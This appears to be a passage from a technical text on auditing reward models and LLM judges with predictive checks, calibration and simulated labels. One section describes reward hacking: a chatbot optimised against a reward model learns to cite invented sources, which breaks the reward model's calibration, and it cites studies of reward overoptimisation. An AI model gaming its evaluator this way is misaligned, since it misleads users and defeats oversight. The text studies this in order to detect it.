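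Lamparth and colleagues also prove, more generally, that no score computed on the fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias or lowers the true quality of the chatbot's answers, even if the auditor knows the true reward for every answer in the set. The overall verdict rate, a histogram of rewards and an inputs-given-outcome check would therefore all fail if the auditor ran them only on those answers. A histogram of expressed confidence in the newly trained chatbot's answers would reveal the shift. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a correction with at least two chatbots optimised against the corrected reward, and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy alongside accuracy. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed had enough reported results to show that the bias had gone rather than moved.

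### Preferences that no set of scores can reproduce

Circular preferences are hard to see in simple summaries, and Bradley–Terry scores cannot reproduce them. In the earlier example of three responses, each wins as often as it loses, so the overall verdict rate is normal and a histogram of the fitted scores would show three equal values.

Huang, Sun and Yang (2026), in *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, looked for this kind of misfit in the verdicts of two LLM judges, GPT-5 and M-Prometheus-14B. The judges compared 20 chatbots in all 190 pairs on 80 questions, each in five wordings. For every category of question, Huang and colleagues fitted one Bradley–Terry score per chatbot and applied four diagnostics. Three used the fitting data: the overall deviance, the largest standardised residual for any pair, and the part of the results that runs in circles.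 The fourth compared the log loss on held-out verdicts with that of a simpler method, which predicts each pair's result from its own past win rate:

$$\Delta = \text{loss}_{\text{Bradley–Terry}} - \text{loss}_{\text{win rates}}.$$

A positive Δ suggests that the scores don't capture something systematic about particular pairs. With GPT-5 as the judge and all verdicts included, two of the eight categories had at least two warnings, two had one, and four had none. The average Δ was −0.001, so the scores predicted slightly better than the win rates did.

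That is weaker evidence of a good fit than it seems, because the win-rate method has to estimate 190 numbers and the Bradley–Terry model only 19 scores. With 25 verdicts per pair, for example, chance errors in an estimated win rate add about 0.02 to its expected loss. The Bradley–Terry model can therefore have the lower loss despite a moderate systematic error. Residuals for particular pairs and circles are more direct evidence of fit.

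Huang and colleagues also discarded the sets of verdicts with the most circles before fitting. The rankings then agreed better with those from human votes on Chatbot Arena, and no category with GPT-5 as the judge produced more than one warning. The better agreement is useful, but there were few warnings partly because the discarded verdicts were the ones the model fits worst.

These scores rank whole chatbots and the labels come from LLM judges, so the results are weak evidence of how often human preferences are cyclic (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A). The same diagnostics would work on human labels. LLM judges can produce cycles, but a trained reward model can't, because it gives each response a single score. Any cycles in its training labels can therefore appear only as residuals.

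### What a posterior over rewards adds

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) infer a probability distribution over rewards, whereas most reward models have a single set of weights. They compare a small language model with a version of it trained to be less toxic, and treat the trained version's completion of each prompt as the preferred one. The reward is a weighted sum of features from a fixed language model, and the weights have a normal prior. The Bradley–Terry model connects rewards to preferences. They approximate the posterior by treating the weights as independent normal variables.

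The audit has three stages, the first two of which examine uncertainty. Bou and colleagues divide the pairs into rounds, use each round's posterior as the next round's prior, and check that the posterior narrows. They also insert irrelevant keywords into prompts. They expect this to increase uncertainty in a sound reward model and reduce it in one that relies on a shortcut. In the last stage, they train the original model with the inferred reward and compare the drop in toxicity with the drop from training with the true reward.

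Narrowing is a poor test of whether the model is right. They interpret a posterior that widens as a sign of conflicting data or a wrong model. But if the approximation is fully optimised, the variance of weight j after a round satisfies

$$\frac{1}{s_{j,\text{new}}^2} = \frac{1}{s_{j,\text{old}}^2} + a^2\sum_i E\big[p_i(1-p_i)\big]\,d_{ij}^2,$$

where dᵢⱼ is the difference in feature j between the two completions of pair i, pᵢ is the predicted preference, and a is a fixed scale. Every term in the sum is zero or positive, so the variance can't increase, even if someone assigns the labels in a new round at random. Widening could come only from incomplete optimisation. This is another check that a badly wrong model passes.

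The keyword test is more informative because it measures the response to an edit. The training test shows whether the inferred reward helps reduce toxicity. Bou and colleagues also report calibration and how often the inferred reward ranks the preferred completion higher, and these do compare predictions with data. But the true reward comes from a toxicity classifier, so none of these results measure agreement with people.

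None of the three stages simulates preferences from the posterior and compares them with real ones, although having a posterior makes this easier than for most reward models. An auditor could draw a set of weights, simulate a winner for each held-out pair, and check whether the simulated winners resemble the real ones in length, wording or topic, because comparing the overall win rate would again not help.

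## When data simulated from a learned model are not a valid reference

Simulated winners are useful for checking a reward model only if a correct model would have produced winners like the real ones under the same conditions. Otherwise the reference distribution has the wrong location or width, so a good reward model can fail the check and a bad one can pass, even if the test quantity is well chosen.

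### Where the inputs come from

A classifier has no model of its inputs, so the standard check simulates labels at the real ones. An analyst who can't use the real emails, perhaps for privacy reasons, might generate artificial ones instead. The comparison then depends on two models. Write E_gen for an average over generated inputs. For any feature f,

$$E[f(x)\,y] - E_{\text{gen}}[f(x)\,p(x)] = E\big[f(x)\,(y-p(x))\big] + \Big(E[f(x)\,p(x)] - E_{\text{gen}}[f(x)\,p(x)]\Big).$$

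The first term on the right is the weighted residual, which measures the classifier's error. The term in large brackets is the generator's error.

In the spam example, 300 of the 500 messages with links were spam, as were 100 of the 500 without, so the filter's scores of 0.6 for messages with links and 0.2 for those without are correct. Suppose a generator puts links in 70% of messages instead of 50%. The simulations then contain 480 spam messages per 1,000 instead of 400, and 88% of the simulated spam has a link, compared with 75% of the real spam. Both differences come entirely from the generator's extra links, even though they make the filter seem to overrate links.

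The two errors can also cancel. A filter that gives a spam probability of 0.75 to messages with links and 0.17 to the rest is wrong about both. If the generator puts links in only 40% of messages, the simulated data contain 300 spam messages with links and 100 without, the same as the real data. On the real inputs, the filter predicts 458 spam messages, which is more than four standard deviations above the actual 400.

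Generated inputs make sense when the analyst is checking a whole system, such as a chatbot together with the reward model that scores it. Even then, the analyst should compare generated inputs with real ones before using any labels.

### How a generator draws its hidden variables

Many generators draw a few hidden variables z from a simple prior and then draw an input x that depends on z. After fitting such a model, an analyst can draw z in several ways, and whether the model passes a check can depend on which one the analyst uses.

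In *Aggregated Posterior Predictive Checks for Generative Modeling*, Dutta and Moran (September 2026) compare three. The analyst can draw z from the prior, as the model itself prescribes. For per-sample draws, the analyst takes each real case in turn, draws z from its posterior p(z | xᵢ), and generates a new version of that case. For aggregated-posterior draws, the analyst picks a real case at random for every new example and then does the same, which amounts to drawing z from

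$$q_{\text{agg}}(z) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p(z \mid x_i).$$

They tested all three on a simple model in which ten measurements are weighted sums of two hidden variables plus noise. They simulated 500 data sets, each with 5,000 cases for fitting, 5,000 for drawing hidden variables and 1,000 held out for the check. The test quantity was the average of all the measurements. The model's prior was correct in one version of the experiment. In the other, it had a mean of 0, while the true hidden variables formed two clusters and averaged 1.8.

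| Source of z | p-values when the prior is correct | p-values when the prior is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | About uniform | Almost always a failed check |
| Each case's posterior | Not uniform | Almost always a failed check |
| Aggregated posterior | About uniform | About uniform |

Checks that use per-sample draws reject even a correct model because the draws leave out a source of variation. The real average depends on which 1,000 cases happen to be in the holdout set. The simulated averages all start from a single, different set of 1,000 cases, so they differ only by fresh noise. Dutta and Moran give a formula for the resulting distortion. With their settings and a test quantity that follows one hidden variable, the gap between real and simulated averages varies 9.5 times as much as expected from the simulations. About 86% of correct models would then get a p-value below 0.05 or above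 0.95. Per-sample draws are better suited to data where the analyst can split each case, such as documents with half of their words held out.

A model can pass a check that uses draws from the aggregated posterior even if its prior is wrong, as the table shows. Passing may also be weak evidence about the model's structure. If a model could recover z exactly from x and then rebuild x exactly from z, its replications would be resampled real cases, and it would pass with any prior.

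Dutta and Moran also tested variational autoencoders, in which one neural network infers z from x and another generates x from z. On two kinds of simulated data with frequent extreme values, the p-values from aggregated-posterior draws were not uniform, and in the simpler case they clustered near 0 and 1. Models with more flexible priors did about as well as these draws. On daily returns of two stock indices and on images of handwritten digits, the p-values were consistent with uniform. But when they fitted a second generator to the hidden variables instead of resampling them, the p-values for the stock returns were no longer uniform.

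The results on real data are the weaker evidence. Each data set had one test quantity, such as the share of days on which both indices made a large move in the same direction. Dutta and Moran also formed the fitting and holdout sets by resampling the same observations with replacement. If some observations ended up in both sets, the check would have been easier to pass.

### One network is one estimate

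A trained network has a single set of weights, so its simulations leave out uncertainty about the parameters. Suppose a model's only job is to estimate an average from N_train cases, and the analyst checks it on N_new others. Each case has variance σ². The gap between the new average and the estimate has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{N_{\text{new}}} + \frac{1}{N_{\text{train}}}\right),$$

but simulations from the fixed estimate have a variance of only σ²/N_new. If the two sets are equal in size, a two-sided check at the 5% level rejects a correctly specified model 17% of the time. With ten times as many training cases as new ones, it does so 6% of the time. Dutta and Moran prove a more general version. With a fixed estimate, the holdout set must be small compared with the training set, whereas with posterior draws the two can be similar in size.

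Whether those extra rejections are false alarms depends on the purpose of the check. An auditor of a finished reward model wants to know whether its probabilities are right, and errors caused by too little training data still count. Data simulated from the fixed weights are therefore the correct reference for the audit. A developer may instead want to know whether the type of model is suitable and more data would fix the remaining errors. The developer needs simulations that include parameter uncertainty. Training several networks on resampled labels is a rough way to get them, but it takes a lot of compute for a large model.

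A network that has memorised its training labels passes checks against those labels even where they are wrong. Suppose 100 of 1,000 training labels are annotators' mistakes and the network gives every recorded label a probability of 0.99. A replicated data set then reproduces about 99 of the 100 mistakes. Having other annotators relabel the inputs would expose the mistakes, because most wouldn't recur.

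### Labels that share an annotator or a prompt

The standard simulation flips a separate coin for each label. Real labels often come in groups. Suppose 50 annotators judge 20 answers each, and some are stricter than others, so that two labels from the same annotator have a correlation of 0.1 beyond what p(x) explains. With m labels per annotator and correlation ρ, the variance of the overall average is larger than under independence by a factor of

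$$1 + (m-1)\rho = 1 + 19 \times 0.1 = 2.9.$$

The true standard deviation is therefore √2.9, or about 1.7, times the one from independent simulation. If people accept half of the answers, the real total has a standard deviation of 27, while the simulated totals have a standard deviation of 16. A marginal check at the 5% level would reject a correct model 25% of the time.

More labels from the same people would widen the gap between the true spread and the simulated one. With 200 labels per person, the true spread is 4.6 times the simulated one. The true standard deviation of the acceptance rate can't fall below about 2.2 percentage points, however many answers these 50 annotators judge.

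For a conditional check, the effect depends on how the feature varies within each annotator's batch. If ρ_f is the correlation of the centred feature between two cases with the same annotator, the factor becomes 1 + (m − 1)ρρ_f. If every annotator works in only one language, ρ_f is 1 for language, and a check on language has the full factor of 2.9. If every annotator judges ten long answers and ten short ones, ρ_f is −1/19 for length and the factor is 0.9. An annotator's strictness then affects long and short answers equally and cancels in the comparison, so the check raises slightly too few alarms instead of too many. Similarly, when answers share a prompt, a check on the prompt's topic gets the full factor, while a check on length may not.

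An auditor can simulate correlated labels without changing any predicted probability:

1. Draw a standard normal number a for each annotator.
2. Draw another standard normal number e for each label, and compute u = √r·a + √(1 − r)·e.
3. Set the label to 1 if Φ(u) is below p(x), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Each label is still 1 with probability p(x), but labels from the same annotator now tend to agree. When p(x) is 0.5, setting r to 0.16 gives a correlation of 0.1. The auditor can estimate r from the real labels, but if each annotator handles a single language, the filter's error on Portuguese mail pushes all the Portuguese annotators' residuals in the same direction. This raises the estimate of r and widens the reference distribution, so the check may miss the error. Where annotators know more than one language, it is safer to mix languages within each annotator's batch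 before collecting any labels.

### Labels from the judge itself

Human labels are slow to collect, so an auditor may use labels from a language model instead. If that model is the judge under audit, the "real" and simulated labels come from the same distribution. Suppose the judge accepts long answers with probability 0.7 and short ones with probability 0.3, while people accept half of each. Marginal and conditional checks will both pass because they compare the judge only with itself. They will also pass if the labels come from a smaller model that has learned to copy the judge.

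Mixing in some human labels only partly solves the problem. If people supply a randomly chosen share w of the labels and the judge supplies the rest, every average residual shrinks to w times its true size. With a quarter of the labels from people, an error of 0.2 appears as 0.05 and the auditor needs about 16 times as many labels to detect it, so checking only the human quarter would work better.

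A model's agreement with itself can be interesting, but it does not show that the model is correct. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B to answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with its earlier answers still in the prompt. The average probability of each option drifted for about the first five answers and then settled. Most of the drift disappeared when they first gave the model five answers that it had produced separately. They describe this as a test of whether the model's predictions are consistent with each other, not whether they match an external truth, so a model that always picks the same wrong option would pass.

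Because of this drift, an LLM judge that grades a long batch of answers in one conversation may change its standards along the way, so it should grade each answer in a new conversation. To test whether its verdicts are right, the auditor needs labels from people who haven't seen the verdicts, or a record such as an answer key. Labels from a different language model, such as the GPT-5 labels that Landesberg and Narayan use, are a compromise because they can reveal only the judge's errors that the other model doesn't share.

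### When a chatbot trains against the evaluator

A check with good human labels can still go out of date. Suppose a reward model gives 1,000 answers a score of 0.8. People approve of 85% of the 900 ordinary answers but only 35% of the other 100, which cite sources that don't exist. Overall they approve of 800, so the score is perfectly calibrated. A chatbot trained to earn high rewards may learn to invent sources as an easy way to get them. If 600 of its next 1,000 answers with that score cite invented sources, people will approve of only 55%, even though neither the reward model nor people's preferences have changed.

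Calibration breaks when training changes the mix of answers that receive a given score. Picking answers by their score wouldn't by itself cause this. If the chatbot stayed the same and developers kept only the highest-scoring answers, an answer with a score of 0.8 would be as likely to contain an invented source as before. A check on invented sources would have found the error beforehand, since a 45-point gap is easy to see in 100 cases. But if the original chatbot had invented a source only once in 10,000 answers, the auditor would have had almost no such answers to check.

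In an early demonstration from 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgment, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimised chatbots against the smaller models. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's scores rose at first and then fell.

In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) measured calibration while training a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, on maths problems. The reward was a much larger judge's probability that the final answer was correct. They calibrated the judge once, on 1,024 answers from four other models, and then froze it. They also checked each of the 25,600 training answers against an answer key, but did not use the results in the reward.

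The judge's average score stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy throughout the 100 training steps. This marginal check, repeated on each new set of answers, showed no sign that the small model was learning to fool the judge. The judge's average calibration error across bands of scores was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a judge that had the same underlying model but used ordinary next-word probabilities. Training with the frozen judge raised accuracy on a standard test from 72.2% to 76.8%, and training with the answer key raised it to 76.9%.

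On 1,758 problems that the small model usually got wrong, the judge was overconfident, with an average score of 0.28 when only 17% of the answers were correct. Agnihotri and Kapoor attribute this to calibration labels from problems of mixed difficulty, and the direction of the judge's errors supports their explanation. Of the answers used for calibration, 36% were correct. The judge's scores were too low on the full training set, where the small model probably did much better than that, and too high on the hard problems, where it did worse. A fixed intercept would produce this pattern, so the overconfidence seems to come from the choice of problems more than from anything the small model learned in training.

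If the base rate alone had changed, lowering the intercept would correct the scores. A drop from 36% to 17% correct lowers the log odds by 1.0, which turns a score of 0.5 into 0.27. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggested recalibrating on about 100 labelled answers to hard problems but had not yet tried it. On programming tasks, where the judge was also overconfident, a similar correction reduced the calibration error from 0.14 to 0.09.

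These results come from one training run per reward, on maths only, with a judge made by the researchers' own company. A hundred steps may be too few for a small model to learn to exploit a judge 15 times its size. The calibration error pools all answers with similar scores, so it could miss the kind of error in the invented-sources example. Agnihotri and Kapoor did check answer length, which a model might increase to exploit the judge. Answers grew about a quarter longer, but they grew just as much in the run that used the answer key, which suggests that longer reasoning helped the model solve problems.

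The general remedy is to repeat the check as training proceeds, using newly labeled answers from the current chatbot. Lamparth and colleagues' proof about fixed sets of answers also supports this approach. Without an answer key, somebody has to pay for the new labels at every stage.

### A language model that generates its own replications

Developers often adapt a language model to a task through in-context learning, which means putting labelled examples in its prompt without changing its weights. For example, an LLM judge's prompt might contain 20 comparisons labelled by people. A model adapted this way has no explicit parameters for the task, so there is no θ to draw from a posterior. But unlike a classifier, it can write new inputs as well as label them.

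Jesson, Beltran-Velez and Blei (2024), in *Can Generative AI Solve Your In-Context Learning Problem?*, use this ability to build a predictive check. The idea is that a long enough data set generated from some θ contains nearly the same information as θ itself. An imagined data set can therefore take its place:

1. Put n real examples in the prompt. Have the model write another example, both input and label, add it to the prompt, and repeat until there are N. The result, x^N, stands in for one draw of θ.
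2. With x^N in the prompt, generate a replicated data set, with each example drawn independently.
3. Compute the model's average loss per token (a word or part of a word) on the replicated data and on held-out real data, again with x^N in the prompt.
4. Repeat, and count how often the replicated loss is at least as large as the real one.

In symbols, with g for the average loss,

$$p = \Pr\big(g(x^{\text{rep}}, x^N) \ge g(x^{\text{test}}, x^N) \,\big|\, x^n, x^{\text{test}}\big).$$

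A small value means that the real data fit the model worse than data simulated from it do. A version that needs less computation leaves out the additional examples generated by the model and uses only the n real ones throughout. Jesson and colleagues show the limitation of this version with two models. In the first, θ is uncertain, but predictions would be almost perfect if θ were known. In the second, θ is known but the data are noisy. Both models can give the same prediction for the next case, so the simpler version can't distinguish them, while the full version can show that the first model needs more examples.

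They tested whether small p-values identify tasks that a model can't do. Llama-2 7B did well at classifying the sentiment of film reviews and the topics of news articles. It was barely better than chance at deciding whether two medical questions mean the same thing and whether one sentence follows from another. With 4 to 64 examples in the prompt, the full version of the test separated the two groups better than chance at every threshold from 0.01 to 0.5. The lower-compute version raised fewer false alarms but missed more of the hard tasks, and the full version generally did better. For Gemma-2 9B, the full version was the worse choice because it often rejected tasks the model could do, and only the lower-compute version's p-values separated the sentiment task from the medical one.

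In the language experiments, each p-value came from only 20 replications, so it was always a multiple of 0.05. Thresholds of 0.01 and 0.05 were therefore equivalent, since both flag a task only if none of the 20 replicated losses is as high as the real one.

It is also unclear whether the p-value reflects errors in the inputs or in the labels, because the loss is averaged over every token of an example, including the input. If a review has 25 tokens and its label has one, the label's loss has a weight of 1/26 in the average. A drop in the probability of the correct label from 0.95 to 0.5 then adds 0.025 to the average loss per token, and an unusual writing style in the reviews could easily add more. The spam filter has the same problem when it is checked against a generated set of emails.

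Scoring only the labels at real inputs would remove the mixture, but the check would no longer identify tasks that a model can't do. A model that always predicts 0.5 has the same loss on real and simulated labels, so it passes the check. When the method flags a task on which a model is guessing, the flag must come from the wording of the inputs or from overconfident guesses.

The full version also relies on an assumption about the language model. Jesson and colleagues prove that, with infinitely many imagined examples, their p-value equals the ordinary posterior predictive one if the model behaves like a Bayesian model of exchangeable data, meaning data whose order carries no information. *Bayesian Predictive Inference Beyond Martingales* (2025) states the underlying result, which is that under exchangeability this kind of repeated sampling recovers the standard posterior. One consequence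 is the martingale property. Given the same n examples, the prediction for the next case must equal the prediction for a case k steps later, averaged over everything the model might generate in between:

$$p(x_{n+1} = x \mid x_{1:n}) = p(x_{n+k} = x \mid x_{1:n}).$$

If it doesn't hold, the model changes its mind on average by reading its own inventions, which contain no new information.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, found that Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 violated the property on artificial data from known distributions. In one example the property held for short generated sequences and failed for longer ones. Kim, Lee and colleagues had a model answer one question repeatedly and found nearly the reverse, with early drift followed by stability. Neither experiment used the same set-up as Jesson and colleagues, who had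 the model imagine ten examples, so we can't tell from them whether ten is enough or already too many. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) reports that reordering the examples in a prompt can change a model's predictions, which rules out exact Bayesian behaviour for current models.

Even a model that satisfies the property can give the wrong uncertainty. Frazier and Wang (2026), in *Concentration and Calibration in Predictive Bayesian Inference*, repeatedly extended small data sets with a normal model and built 95% intervals from the results. When the real data came from a skewed distribution, the intervals for the mean contained the true value about 94% of the time. With 500 observations, the intervals for the median contained the true value in only 0.5% of data sets. A predictive check on skewness rejected the normal model in at least 99% of the skewed data sets,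 but a check on the variance never rejected it, because the model takes its variance from the data. A reference distribution built from a model's own continuations can therefore be adequate for one quantity but badly wrong for another.

An auditor can test the assumption for a given judge and task. Shuffling the labelled examples in the prompt should barely change the judge's probabilities. Adding examples generated by the judge should also barely change them, on average over many such additions. If either change is larger than the errors the auditor is looking for, the imagined data sets are not a usable substitute for draws of θ. In that case, the auditor can hold the prompt fixed, treat the judge as an ordinary classifier with a single p(x) for each input, and compare simulated labels with new human ones.
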